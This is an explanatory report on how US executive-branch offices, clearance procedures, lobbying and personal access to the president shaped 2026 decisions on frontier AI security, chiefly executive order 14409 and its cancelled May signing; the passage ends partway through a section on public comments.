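# Institutional factors that slow US executive-branch decisions on AI security

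## How the US executive branch makes AI security policy

AI security policy consists of government decisions meant to limit the harm that advanced AI could do to national security. It includes testing models, setting rules on who may use them, and defending computer networks against attackers who use AI. In the United States, the president and executive departments make many of these decisions without a new act of Congress. The decisions of 2026 mostly concern frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and what hackers can do with them.

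Some of those decisions took days, while others took months, ended up weaker than the draft, or were not made public. Explaining these differences requires knowing who takes part, which legal tools they have, and which steps take the most time.

### The offices

No single office owns the subject. Nine come up again and again in the events of 2026.

- The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for security and foreign policy. Its staff call the departments together and work out a common position, but they cannot regulate a company.
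- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), also in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across agencies.
- The National Economic Council (NEC) does for economic policy what the NSC does for security, so it is a natural place for worries about cost to industry.
- The Commerce Department runs most export controls. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
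- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects classified government systems. Since June 2026 its director has also decided which models are capable enough at hacking to need special handling.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, can give binding instructions to civilian federal agencies. To the operators of power grids and hospitals it can mostly offer help and advice.
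- The Treasury deals with banks and imposes financial sanctions, and since June 2026 it has had the job of setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws.
- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces, sets the terms of those contracts, and contains the NSA.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and advises the president on what they know. Since October 2026 the director has also led the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy.

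The central document of the year is executive order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order assigns tasks to most of these offices but none to the NEC or the Director of National Intelligence. It gives Commerce only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

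Some of these bodies have newer names in recent documents. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the administration has since officially used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies need not rewrite older regulations or contracts. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition that Congress could enact. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* shows, but readers still need the old name to search for its older work.

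### The instruments

An executive order is a signed presidential directive to federal agencies. It can impose obligations on a private company only if Congress has already given some part of the government the power to do so, and a later president can revoke it with a signature.

Agencies issue their own directives. CISA's Binding Operational Directives, for example, require federal civilian agencies to fix a flaw or change a setting by a given date. These directives do not apply to private firms, the states or the military's networks.

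Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a firm sends a listed technology abroad. It can also impose that requirement on a single firm by letter, without the public comment period that most regulations go through. Export controls are probably the quickest of the executive branch's legally binding tools.

CAISI's testing rests on voluntary agreements, which are not binding in court. The accord that AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, and under it the industry would in effect police itself, according to AP's *Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). Voluntary agreements can still be slow to carry out. Officials and signatories met on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, to set dates for the accord's first controls, with an outside auditor due by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according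 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### How an order gets written

Making an executive order is often closer to a negotiation between the White House and agencies than to a president acting alone. The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige found this by studying archival records of more than 500 orders from the 1930s onward. According to Rosenblum's summary in *Pluralizing the Executive*, only about 20% were "unilaterally" the work of the president's staff, while the departments that run programmes largely wrote over 40% with little involvement from the president. Significant orders come more often from the White House, especially when a president wants to get ahead of Congress, but even those frequently include a good deal of agency input.

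Whoever writes it, the draft then normally goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also prepares the federal budget. OMB sends it to the departments with a stake in it, which object, propose wording and sometimes refuse. OMB staff pass revisions between them until the departments agree or someone senior overrules them. Rudalevige (2020) calls this "central clearance" and traces its use for proposed orders to the 1930s. It is partly meant to let departmental experts vet proposals that come from the White House itself. The Justice Department checks that the order is lawful. The staff secretary, who controls the documents that reach the president, then gives him the order to sign. If he signs, the White House sends it to the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes it to give the public official notice, as a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal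 on Regulation's blog, describes.

Clearing an executive order took between 1 and 1,646 days in Rudalevige's sample, according to another post on Notice & Comment. The median was 33 days, but a few very slow orders pulled the mean up to 76.4. These figures exclude 237 orders that were never issued, most often (37.1% of cases, or about 88 orders) because of what Rudalevige calls bureaucratic dissent. Because unissued orders have no signature date, they can't be counted in the average, which therefore understates how much clearance can hold up.

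A president can also skip clearance. In the first weeks of Trump's first term, the White House showed some drafts only to OMB, with orders to keep them confidential, and it bypassed OMB review for Executive Order 13769, which restricted entry from seven majority-Muslim countries. Clearance is a norm that the president can set aside, but doing so means missing the objections it is meant to catch. When a draft on AI stays with the departments for weeks, that is partly because the president has allowed it.

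### Stages and intervals

A decision on AI security passes through five stages: someone gives a warning, officials write a draft, the president or a department head signs it, agencies implement it by carrying out its tasks, and the result is published for people outside government to read. The time between any two of these stages is a decision interval, and it is important to specify which one is meant.

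In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public because of the danger it posed to cybersecurity. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (Binary Breakaway, 2026) traces Executive Order 14409 to that announcement. It is a personal newsletter and weak evidence on motive, though the order's heavy emphasis on cyber capability is consistent with its account. A draft existed by 22 May, when Politico published a leaked copy that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls nearly identical to the final text. Trump signed the order on 2 June, between 33 and 62 days after the Mythos announcement, depending on when in April it was made.

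The low end of that range matches Rudalevige's median, and the high end is below his mean. The comparison is rough because he measured how long orders took to make, and an outside warning comes before any drafting starts. Still, it gives little reason to think this order was unusually slow to reach the president.

Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that they had finished it. The framework was still not public on 13 October, 73 days after the deadline, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out. By then, the wait for publication had lasted longer than the time from warning to signature.

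### Four things that people call delay

Critics use "delay" for at least four different outcomes, and the causes need not be the same.

Late action is the simplest case, in which the government does what it set out to do, but after a deadline or long after the need was clear. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST add AI incidents to the government's existing guidance on incident response. NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices about fifteen months later, on 16 October 2026 (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026).

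The executive branch may act quickly but adopt a weaker policy. The May draft of order 14409 asked developers to give the government up to 90 days of access to their most capable models before releasing them to other partners, and the signed order asks for up to 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, counts this as one of two notable changes; the other added the Commerce Secretary to the consultation. Pompilio's description of the two versions as "nearly identical" is compatible with the shorter access period because very few words changed.

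Unpublished action is harder for outsiders to judge. In August, the White House said that the testing framework was complete but declined to say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). To an outsider, a framework that was running smoothly would look the same as one that existed only on paper.

A deliberate choice not to act is a decision if someone with authority has put it on record. Trump did this for licensing in order 14409, which opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation" and later rules out a licensing scheme under its testing provisions. The lack of a licensing rule should therefore not be attributed to a clearance dispute, since the president has said he does not want such a rule.

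### Biden's order of 2023 and its revocation

The administration had an earlier policy to work from, executive order 14110, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages and covers much more than security. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs among its subjects. The important part for security was a reporting duty. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make developers of the largest models report their training activities and safety test results. The duty initially applied to models that took more than 10^26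 computing operations to train.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025, in the first days of his second term. The law firm Linklaters interprets the revocation as a signal that he wanted lighter regulation. In a further order, which Counsel Stack reprints in its notes to the US Code, he told his advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security to immediately review all policies, directives and regulations that agencies had adopted under Biden's order.

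Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. No law prevents order 14409 from ending as quickly, and any official asked to build a programme on an executive order knows that.

### What order 14409 requires

The second section of Trump's three-page order deals with defence, and nearly all its deadlines fell on 2 July, 30 days after signature. By then, the Secretary of War and the committee responsible for national security systems had to "prioritize" the cyber defence of their own networks. CISA had to issue Binding Operational Directives and other guidance to protect civilian agencies and to make it easier for states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools. The Treasury had to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the ones it found, and decide which patches should go out first.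 OMB had to look for grant money that could support AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The section allowed 60 days to expand federal hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

Some of these tasks are easier to check than others. Anyone can easily check whether a clearinghouse exists on 2 July, but a task to "prioritize" something has no defined endpoint, so a department could claim to have met that deadline on almost any evidence.

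The third section covers frontier models, and everything in it was due in 60 days, on 1 August. The Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War) and CISA (acting for Homeland Security) share the lead. They must consult the White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, as well as the president's science adviser and Commerce. They had to produce a classified process for measuring a model's skill at cyber operations, and a threshold. The NSA director, after consulting other offices, decides whether a model passes the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".

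They also had to design the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government jointly choose which partners get early access.

A clause in section 3 of the order bars agencies from using that section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 preserves the powers that Congress has given to departments, including export control. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation commentary of 26 June, argued that the order was already working as a de facto licensing regime. It noted that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting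 GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Both cases suggest that officials could control a release without a licensing law, but they do not show that officials relied on the order to do so.

Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but sets no deadline. On 5 November, 156 days later, the Justice Department announced a task force on foreign and criminal abuse of AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The closing provisions make all of the order's work subject to available funds and give nobody outside government a right to enforce it in court. If an agency misses a deadline, only its superiors in the executive branch and Congress can act.

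### The main decisions, April to December 2026

The table gives each interval in calendar days and lists the starting event beside it, since the length depends on which event is chosen. For example, the October incident practices came fifteen months after the Action Plan but only about five months after the NIST workshop that they also drew on. The entries for order 14412 and the joint statement on cryptography come from The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

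| Date (2026) | Decision | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs order 14409, having called off a signing in May | 33 to 62 days after the Mythos announcement; 11 after the draft leaked | Federal Register, Pompilio |
| June | Trump signs order 14412 on protecting cryptography | At most 28 days after order 14409 | The Paypers |
| By 26 June | Administration revokes public access to Anthropic's Fable | At most 24 days after order 14409 | Foundation for American Innovation |
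| 1 August | Deadline for the testing framework, which the White House says it met | 60 days after signature; text still unpublished 73 days later | Constantin, Conner |
| 29 September | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence" | 7 days after he urged the change at the UN | MeriTalk |
| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord | 119 days after order 14409 | AP |
| 4 October | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | 5 days after the accord | AP |
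| 16 October | NIST, NSA and CISA publish incident practices | About 15 months after the AI Action Plan | National Law Review |
| 5 November | Justice Department announces its own task force | 32 days after the Super Intelligence Force | Engadget |
| 2 December | ONCD, NSA and CISA issue a joint statement on AI and cryptography | Five to six months after order 14412 | The Paypers |
| 3 December | Officials and companies set dates for the accord's controls | 65 days after the accord | CNA |

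### Weighing the evidence

The dates in the table are fairly well established, but the reasons behind them are much less certain, because drafts and agency comments stay inside the government and most accounts of what happened there come from anonymous sources.

The official text of a presidential order establishes what the president ordered and by when, but not whether anyone carried it out or why the drafters chose a particular number. It is more reliable than any summary of the order, because even competent summaries can change the meaning. For example, EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the order's 30-day period as coming before a model's public release. In the order, the period comes before release to other trusted partners, which can happen well before any public launch.

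Trump told reporters about the May signing, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." This on-the-record statement is good evidence that he made the decision and shows the reason he was willing to give, but it is poor evidence that he had no other reason. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), which carries the quotation, adds that he reportedly acted after several technology executives pushed back. That account would better explain the cause of the postponement, but it is less well supported.

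Unnamed officials are often the only witnesses to a clearance dispute, and they have often taken a side in it. Their accounts deserve more weight when several news organisations have separate sources, or when a leaked detail later matches a published document. A report that repeats another outlet's account adds no evidence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), for example, takes the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day reporting deadline from Reuters, so the two count as one source for it.

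Denials also need careful reading. If a named official flatly denies an unnamed official's allegation, the question remains open, because the person denying it may have as much at stake as the person who leaked it. A denial applies only to the specific claim it addresses. If an official says that no company wrote the order, companies may still have asked for changes. A refusal to comment is not evidence either way.

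## The order cancelled hours before signing in May 2026

On Thursday 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of what became order 14409, roughly three hours before the ceremony. Several news organisations had their own sources in the White House or the AI industry, and their reports make it possible to follow the decision almost hour by hour. The reports agree on most of the sequence but disagree about whose calls changed the president's mind.

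### The draft and the people who had accepted it

The draft had the same voluntary testing scheme and clause against licensing as the signed order, but it allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Earlier versions were probably stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reports that the administration floated a required review and then distanced itself from the idea in early May.

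The White House reached this text after weeks of discussion with "extensive input from tech industry leaders", according to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report. OpenAI supported the outline. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had said publicly that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government", as Cai, Haslett and Wendler reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (2026), a Politico article. Anthropic was also in favour, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

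The drafters thought they also had the support of David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist who was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until late March and kept advising the president afterwards. Earlier that week, the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the staff secretary Will Scharf and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross briefed Sacks on the order. According to an unnamed source in *Silicon override*, he told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter testing period. A senior White House official similarly told Cai and colleagues that officials believed Sacks was "generally happy" with the order.

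The length of the testing period was the main point still in dispute. Three people told Cai and colleagues that industry officials wanted to cut it from 90 days to 14. Industry had more success with another request. One person said companies wanted the intelligence community to lead the reviews, and the version the White House described to them on 19 May gave the NSA the final say over which models counted.

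### Wednesday and Thursday

Industry officials began receiving details of the order on the evening of Tuesday 19 May, less than two days before the planned signing. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office for the following afternoon, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), an essay by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein. The White House had already postponed the signing several times, Gold and Holmes reported for CNN in *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

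Discussions inside the government continued late into Wednesday night. *Silicon override* quotes an anonymous federal official as saying that people still disagreed about how onerous the order would be for industry. That night Sacks began to raise concerns, including that a voluntary review would one day become mandatory, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump. The senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks did so "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it."

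Trump announced the postponement to reporters in the Oval Office that morning. He said that he disliked parts of the text and that the order would get in the way of the American lead over China, adding, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." The Hill's *Trump's last-minute AI order switch exposes White House divides* (2026) reports that the invited companies received notice the same morning, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The White House's email to the guests promised details of a future date.

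In an interview with Politico on Friday, Trump acknowledged that others had lobbied him but claimed the judgement as his own. Asked whether technology executives had complained to him, he said, "I was hearing concerns, but I was also seeing the concerns myself," as Burns, Miller and Haslett reported in *Trump had 'many' concerns about AI draft policy order*.

### Who spoke to Trump, and when

The accounts differ most on whether Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, played a part in the cancellation. Anonymous sources told Axios (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*) and Semafor that they did. *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report published by Gulf News, includes the denials.

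| Account | Sacks | Musk and Zuckerberg | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Objected on Wednesday night and phoned Trump on Thursday morning | Not named; mentions opposition from "some other industry leaders" | A senior White House official and two other people, all anonymous |
| Axios | Spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Spoke to Trump in the same period | Anonymous |
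| *Silicon override* | Spoke to Trump before the postponement | Calls helped persuade Trump not to sign, but one source puts them on Thursday afternoon | Three people familiar with the matter and several officials, all anonymous |
| Semafor | Helped persuade the White House to call it off; no time given | Helped persuade the White House to call it off; no time given | Anonymous |
| Musk and Meta, in Gulf News | No comment on his role | Spoke to Trump only after he had decided | Musk by name, on X; Meta as a company |

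The evidence that Sacks intervened is strong, because several newsrooms reported it and one of the sources was a White House official describing an embarrassment to the White House. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment. The timing is somewhat uncertain, because Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports, citing Politico, that he took the industry's concerns to Trump on Wednesday night. He may have spoken to the president twice.

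The evidence that Musk and Zuckerberg influenced the postponement is weaker. *Silicon override* names them among the people whose calls persuaded Trump, but one of its sources says they spoke to him on Thursday afternoon. Trump had told reporters that morning that he was not signing, so an afternoon call cannot have caused the postponement. That timing is consistent with both men's denials. Musk also wrote that he still did not know what was in the order. Only Axios places the two men's calls before the announcement, and neither Meta nor Musk's company xAI had replied to its questions when it published.

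However, Musk and Meta denied only that they had influenced the postponement of the ceremony. They did not address any decision to shelve the order itself, or what their employees and allies did. The source who described the afternoon calls also said that, after the calls, Trump told his staff the order could not move forward. Semafor's sources said the industry's push succeeded because it found sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff, which would not have required a call from either chief executive.

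Four people familiar with the planning told Cai and colleagues that the signing was also called off because several chief executives could not attend at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send more junior people. This could explain why Trump was willing to move the event, but not why he attacked the text.

### Why a late objection worked

Clearance lets other offices answer an agency's objection, but Sacks made his to the president alone. The drafters had replies to at least two of his arguments, but none of the accounts places them on the Thursday call, and the remark that nobody knew about the call suggests they were absent.

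Sacks also had fewer people to persuade. The drafters needed the Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and several White House offices to accept one text, and then needed Trump to sign it, while Sacks only had to make Trump hesitate. Postponing carried little risk, because a president can still sign a postponed order the next week, whereas a bad order signed in front of the press is harder to undo. By then the order's supporters had already made their case to everyone they thought they had to convince. They believed Sacks was satisfied, so they had little reason to prepare Trump for Sacks's objections.

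Sacks may not have planned this timing. Industry officials received details of the order only on Tuesday night, so their complaints would naturally have reached him on Wednesday. If that is what happened, the short gap between showing companies the text and the scheduled signing contributed to the cancellation.

Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that the White House has no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, and that policy therefore depends on whom the president spoke to last. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and a lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, called the disagreements "healthy tension" and said he was fine with officials "taking time to get this right", according to *Trump calls off AI executive order*, an AP report in the Los Angeles Times.

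Access to the president can also help revive an order. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross to revive this one despite Sacks's initial resistance, according to anonymous sources in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed it on Monday 1 June, and industry sources said that negotiations were still going on the next morning, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Trump signed it in private on 2 June. Because Sacks was part of the discussion with Trump and the staff this time, they could deal with his objections before the signing.

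### The draft and the signed order compared

Gizmodo printed the leaked draft in full, and comparing it with the signed text in the Federal Register confirms BGR's count of two substantive differences. The signed order cuts the 90 days to 30 and adds the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult, between the White House and the director of NIST. The other changes are editorial, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government" and a corrected paragraph number.

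The cut from 90 days to 30 gave the companies that wanted 14 days most of what they asked for. Sacks called the change "a game changer" in a post on X, reproduced in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a "minor win" for the industry. He said Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", since the government would still define a covered frontier model and help choose who gets early access.

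Some accounts credit the final negotiations with more than this. A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing, and that Sacks had secured a voluntary framework. The May draft already had both, and the wording of the clause did not change. Sacks may well have won these points, but he must have won them before 21 May. The same article also misleadingly says the cancelled version had "stricter requirements", when the draft required nothing of AI companies.

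Sacks also says in his post that he obtained an understanding that appears in neither text. Participants agreed, he says, that the order would cover only models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not small updates like the move from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The White House science office also posted that the government was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The order leaves the threshold to the NSA director and does not mention updates. If a later director sets a lower threshold, a developer will be able to cite a social media post but no clause in the order.

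### The case against the order, and the replies

Trump's public argument was that testing would make the United States lose its lead over China. The argument has some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a 90-day window is a real drawback and that a laboratory that takes part will ship later than one that does not. The delay to a public launch could also exceed 90 days. If trusted partners needed a month after the window to repair their systems, the launch would come four months after testing began.

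However, neither Trump nor Sacks is reported to have estimated the delay, and the scheme was voluntary, with a maximum of 90 days. Anthropic was already holding Mythos back without an order. Some administration officials also cited China in support of reviews, saying that without them China could turn the new models against the United States. Bessent wanted to explore a similar framework with Beijing, but WIRED reports that those talks were on hold until the administration settled its domestic policy.

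Sacks raised a narrower worry, that reviews would delay incremental updates. According to *Silicon override*, the drafters replied that the 90 days were an upper limit and that minor updates would not have to wait. This was a reasonable reading of the draft, but it was not in the text, which may be why Sacks wanted the understanding about step-changes.

The fear that voluntary review would become mandatory is harder to answer. Sacks and other technology leaders told Trump that companies might in practice need government approval, and Sacks added that a future administration could abuse the system. White House officials replied that the order would not bind a future administration anyway. That is true, but it weakens their other defence, the clause against licensing, because a future president could drop that clause just as easily.

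A future president would inherit the institutions the order creates. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the order as voluntary in form but creating "significant institutional architecture", including classified benchmarks at the NSA. Once a government has a test, a threshold and staff to apply them, making the test compulsory is a much smaller step. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order as a whole was a step in the right direction, but he worried about misuse by the present administration too. He said the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with, according to Fortune (2026).

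The best reply is that the government can pressure companies without the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that cancelling it leaves access to be negotiated case by case through back channels, an arrangement Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless." They also expect a White House without a process to overreact after a serious AI-enabled attack. The removal of Anthropic's Fable from public access in June supports part of their argument.

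Sacks also told Trump that the order was unnecessary because companies were already cooperating. Companies had indeed agreed to testing. Earlier in May, the Commerce Department had announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, following the Biden administration's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website, which is a poor sign for an arrangement that was supposed to make a formal order unnecessary.

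A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that the order was meant to make testing more robust. The official said companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier evaluations, explaining what they expected their own models to do, and that the government now felt ready to test models alone. This is the strongest argument that the order would have added something, but it comes from one anonymous person who had talked to the administration, not from a test result.

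It was also unclear whether the government could handle the testing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed to a recent three-month span in which companies released six models. If all six had crossed the threshold and used the full 90 days, the government could have been testing six models at once. With 30 days, the average would be two. The shorter period therefore helps testers as well as companies, but it leaves less time to find a dangerous capability in any one model.

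Only one source, a person in the technology industry, asked in Axios whether the 90 days would stop a company from sharing its model with friendly governments that wanted to run their own tests. This was a practical question because Britain has tested American models before their release. The draft did not mention foreign governments. If an allied testing body counts as a "trusted partner", the natural reading is that it would have to wait. The signed order has the same wording, so the change to 30 days shortens any wait but leaves unclear whether allies would have to wait at all.

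Other critics thought the order did too little. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to make testing mandatory. Sources told the Daily Signal that the draft put off deciding what to do if a test found a model too dangerous (Mitchell, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, 2026). The signed order does not address that either. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

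### The calls and the president's own views

One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". This is plausible, since he revoked Biden's order in his first days back in office and signed an order against state AI rules in December 2025. When he signed the June text, Axios again reported that he had not been keen on the May version. But the source thought the order was unnecessary, and it suited opponents to present the decision as the president's own instinct.

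Trump's dislike of regulation cannot explain the timing, because he held the same views on Wednesday, when his staff invited the chief executives to watch him sign. The only reported change overnight was Sacks's objection. Trump then repeated Sacks's point about China, but that is limited evidence of Sacks's influence, since the administration had been making the same point for months. Vance, for example, had talked about winning the AI race at a press briefing on Tuesday.

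Most likely, Sacks's call caused the cancellation, and it worked because Trump had never much wanted the order. A president committed to the text would probably have responded to the same call with a smaller edit or none. There is much less reason to think that Musk or Zuckerberg caused the postponement, though they may have made Trump more reluctant to revive the order.

Twelve days later Trump signed an order that kept almost all of the version he had refused to sign. He had told Politico that he had "many" concerns, but the only large change was a shorter testing period, which Sacks had asked the drafters for before he phoned the president.

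## Lobbying, campaign money and advisory posts

Sacks could stop the May signing with one phone call because he had advised Trump for more than a year. Companies that want similar access work for months or years to get it by hiring lobbyists, commenting on draft policy, funding campaigns and recruiting people who know the administration. Some of their executives also advise the president. Lobbyists and campaign committees must file public reports, so their activity is the easiest to measure, but the most influential contacts may be ones that nobody has to report.

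### Registered lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which subjects they raised and which parts of government they contacted, including the White House and the departments. They do not have to report what position they took or which officials they met. An employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their work for the company, so a chief executive who phones the president a few times a year does not have to register.

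The table gives disclosed spending in millions of dollars. The 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group, except for Anthropic's, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of the industry, and those for the second from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The last entries for Google and Microsoft are only the usual quarterly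 levels given in UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

| Company | All of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 16.62 | 4.1 | 5.3 | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | about 3 | usually at least 2 |
| Nvidia | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
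| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

The lobbying figures for Google are the least certain. Axios reports that Google spent $3.57 million in the second quarter, a third less than Issue One's figure for its parent company, Alphabet. The newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $13.10 million in 2025. Issue One may be counting subsidiaries or outside firms that the other two sources leave out.

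*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a headline figure of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's combined spending in the third quarter, but the amounts in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two under the one in lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why the total is higher than the sum of the three amounts. POGO probably counted something extra, such as fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

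Anthropic spent more than $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. OpenAI also exceeded its 2025 total in those nine months. Meta outspent the two combined in every quarter, but it was on course to spend slightly less than in 2025.

Most of this money has little to do with AI security. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, and Nvidia's discussed 6G networks and quantum computing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's filings are more relevant. Axios reports that in the second quarter, when the White House was negotiating order 14409, Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury, and listed export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards among their issues. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection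 for companies that share information.

Some of the rise in spending is a response to government action, so it is not simply a cause of weak policy. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline, and the company then had to negotiate its way out of them. According to the Financial Times, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), rules on releasing new models moved up the industry's agenda after that episode. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the newspaper that the lobbying aimed as much to deter regulation as to win government support.

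### Comments on draft policy

When an agency writes a regulation, the law generally makes it publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the significant ones. Anyone can read the comments and compare them with the final rule. In early 2025 the White House also invited comments on the AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give companies relief from state laws. Anthropic asked for stronger government testing of models and tighter export controls on chips.

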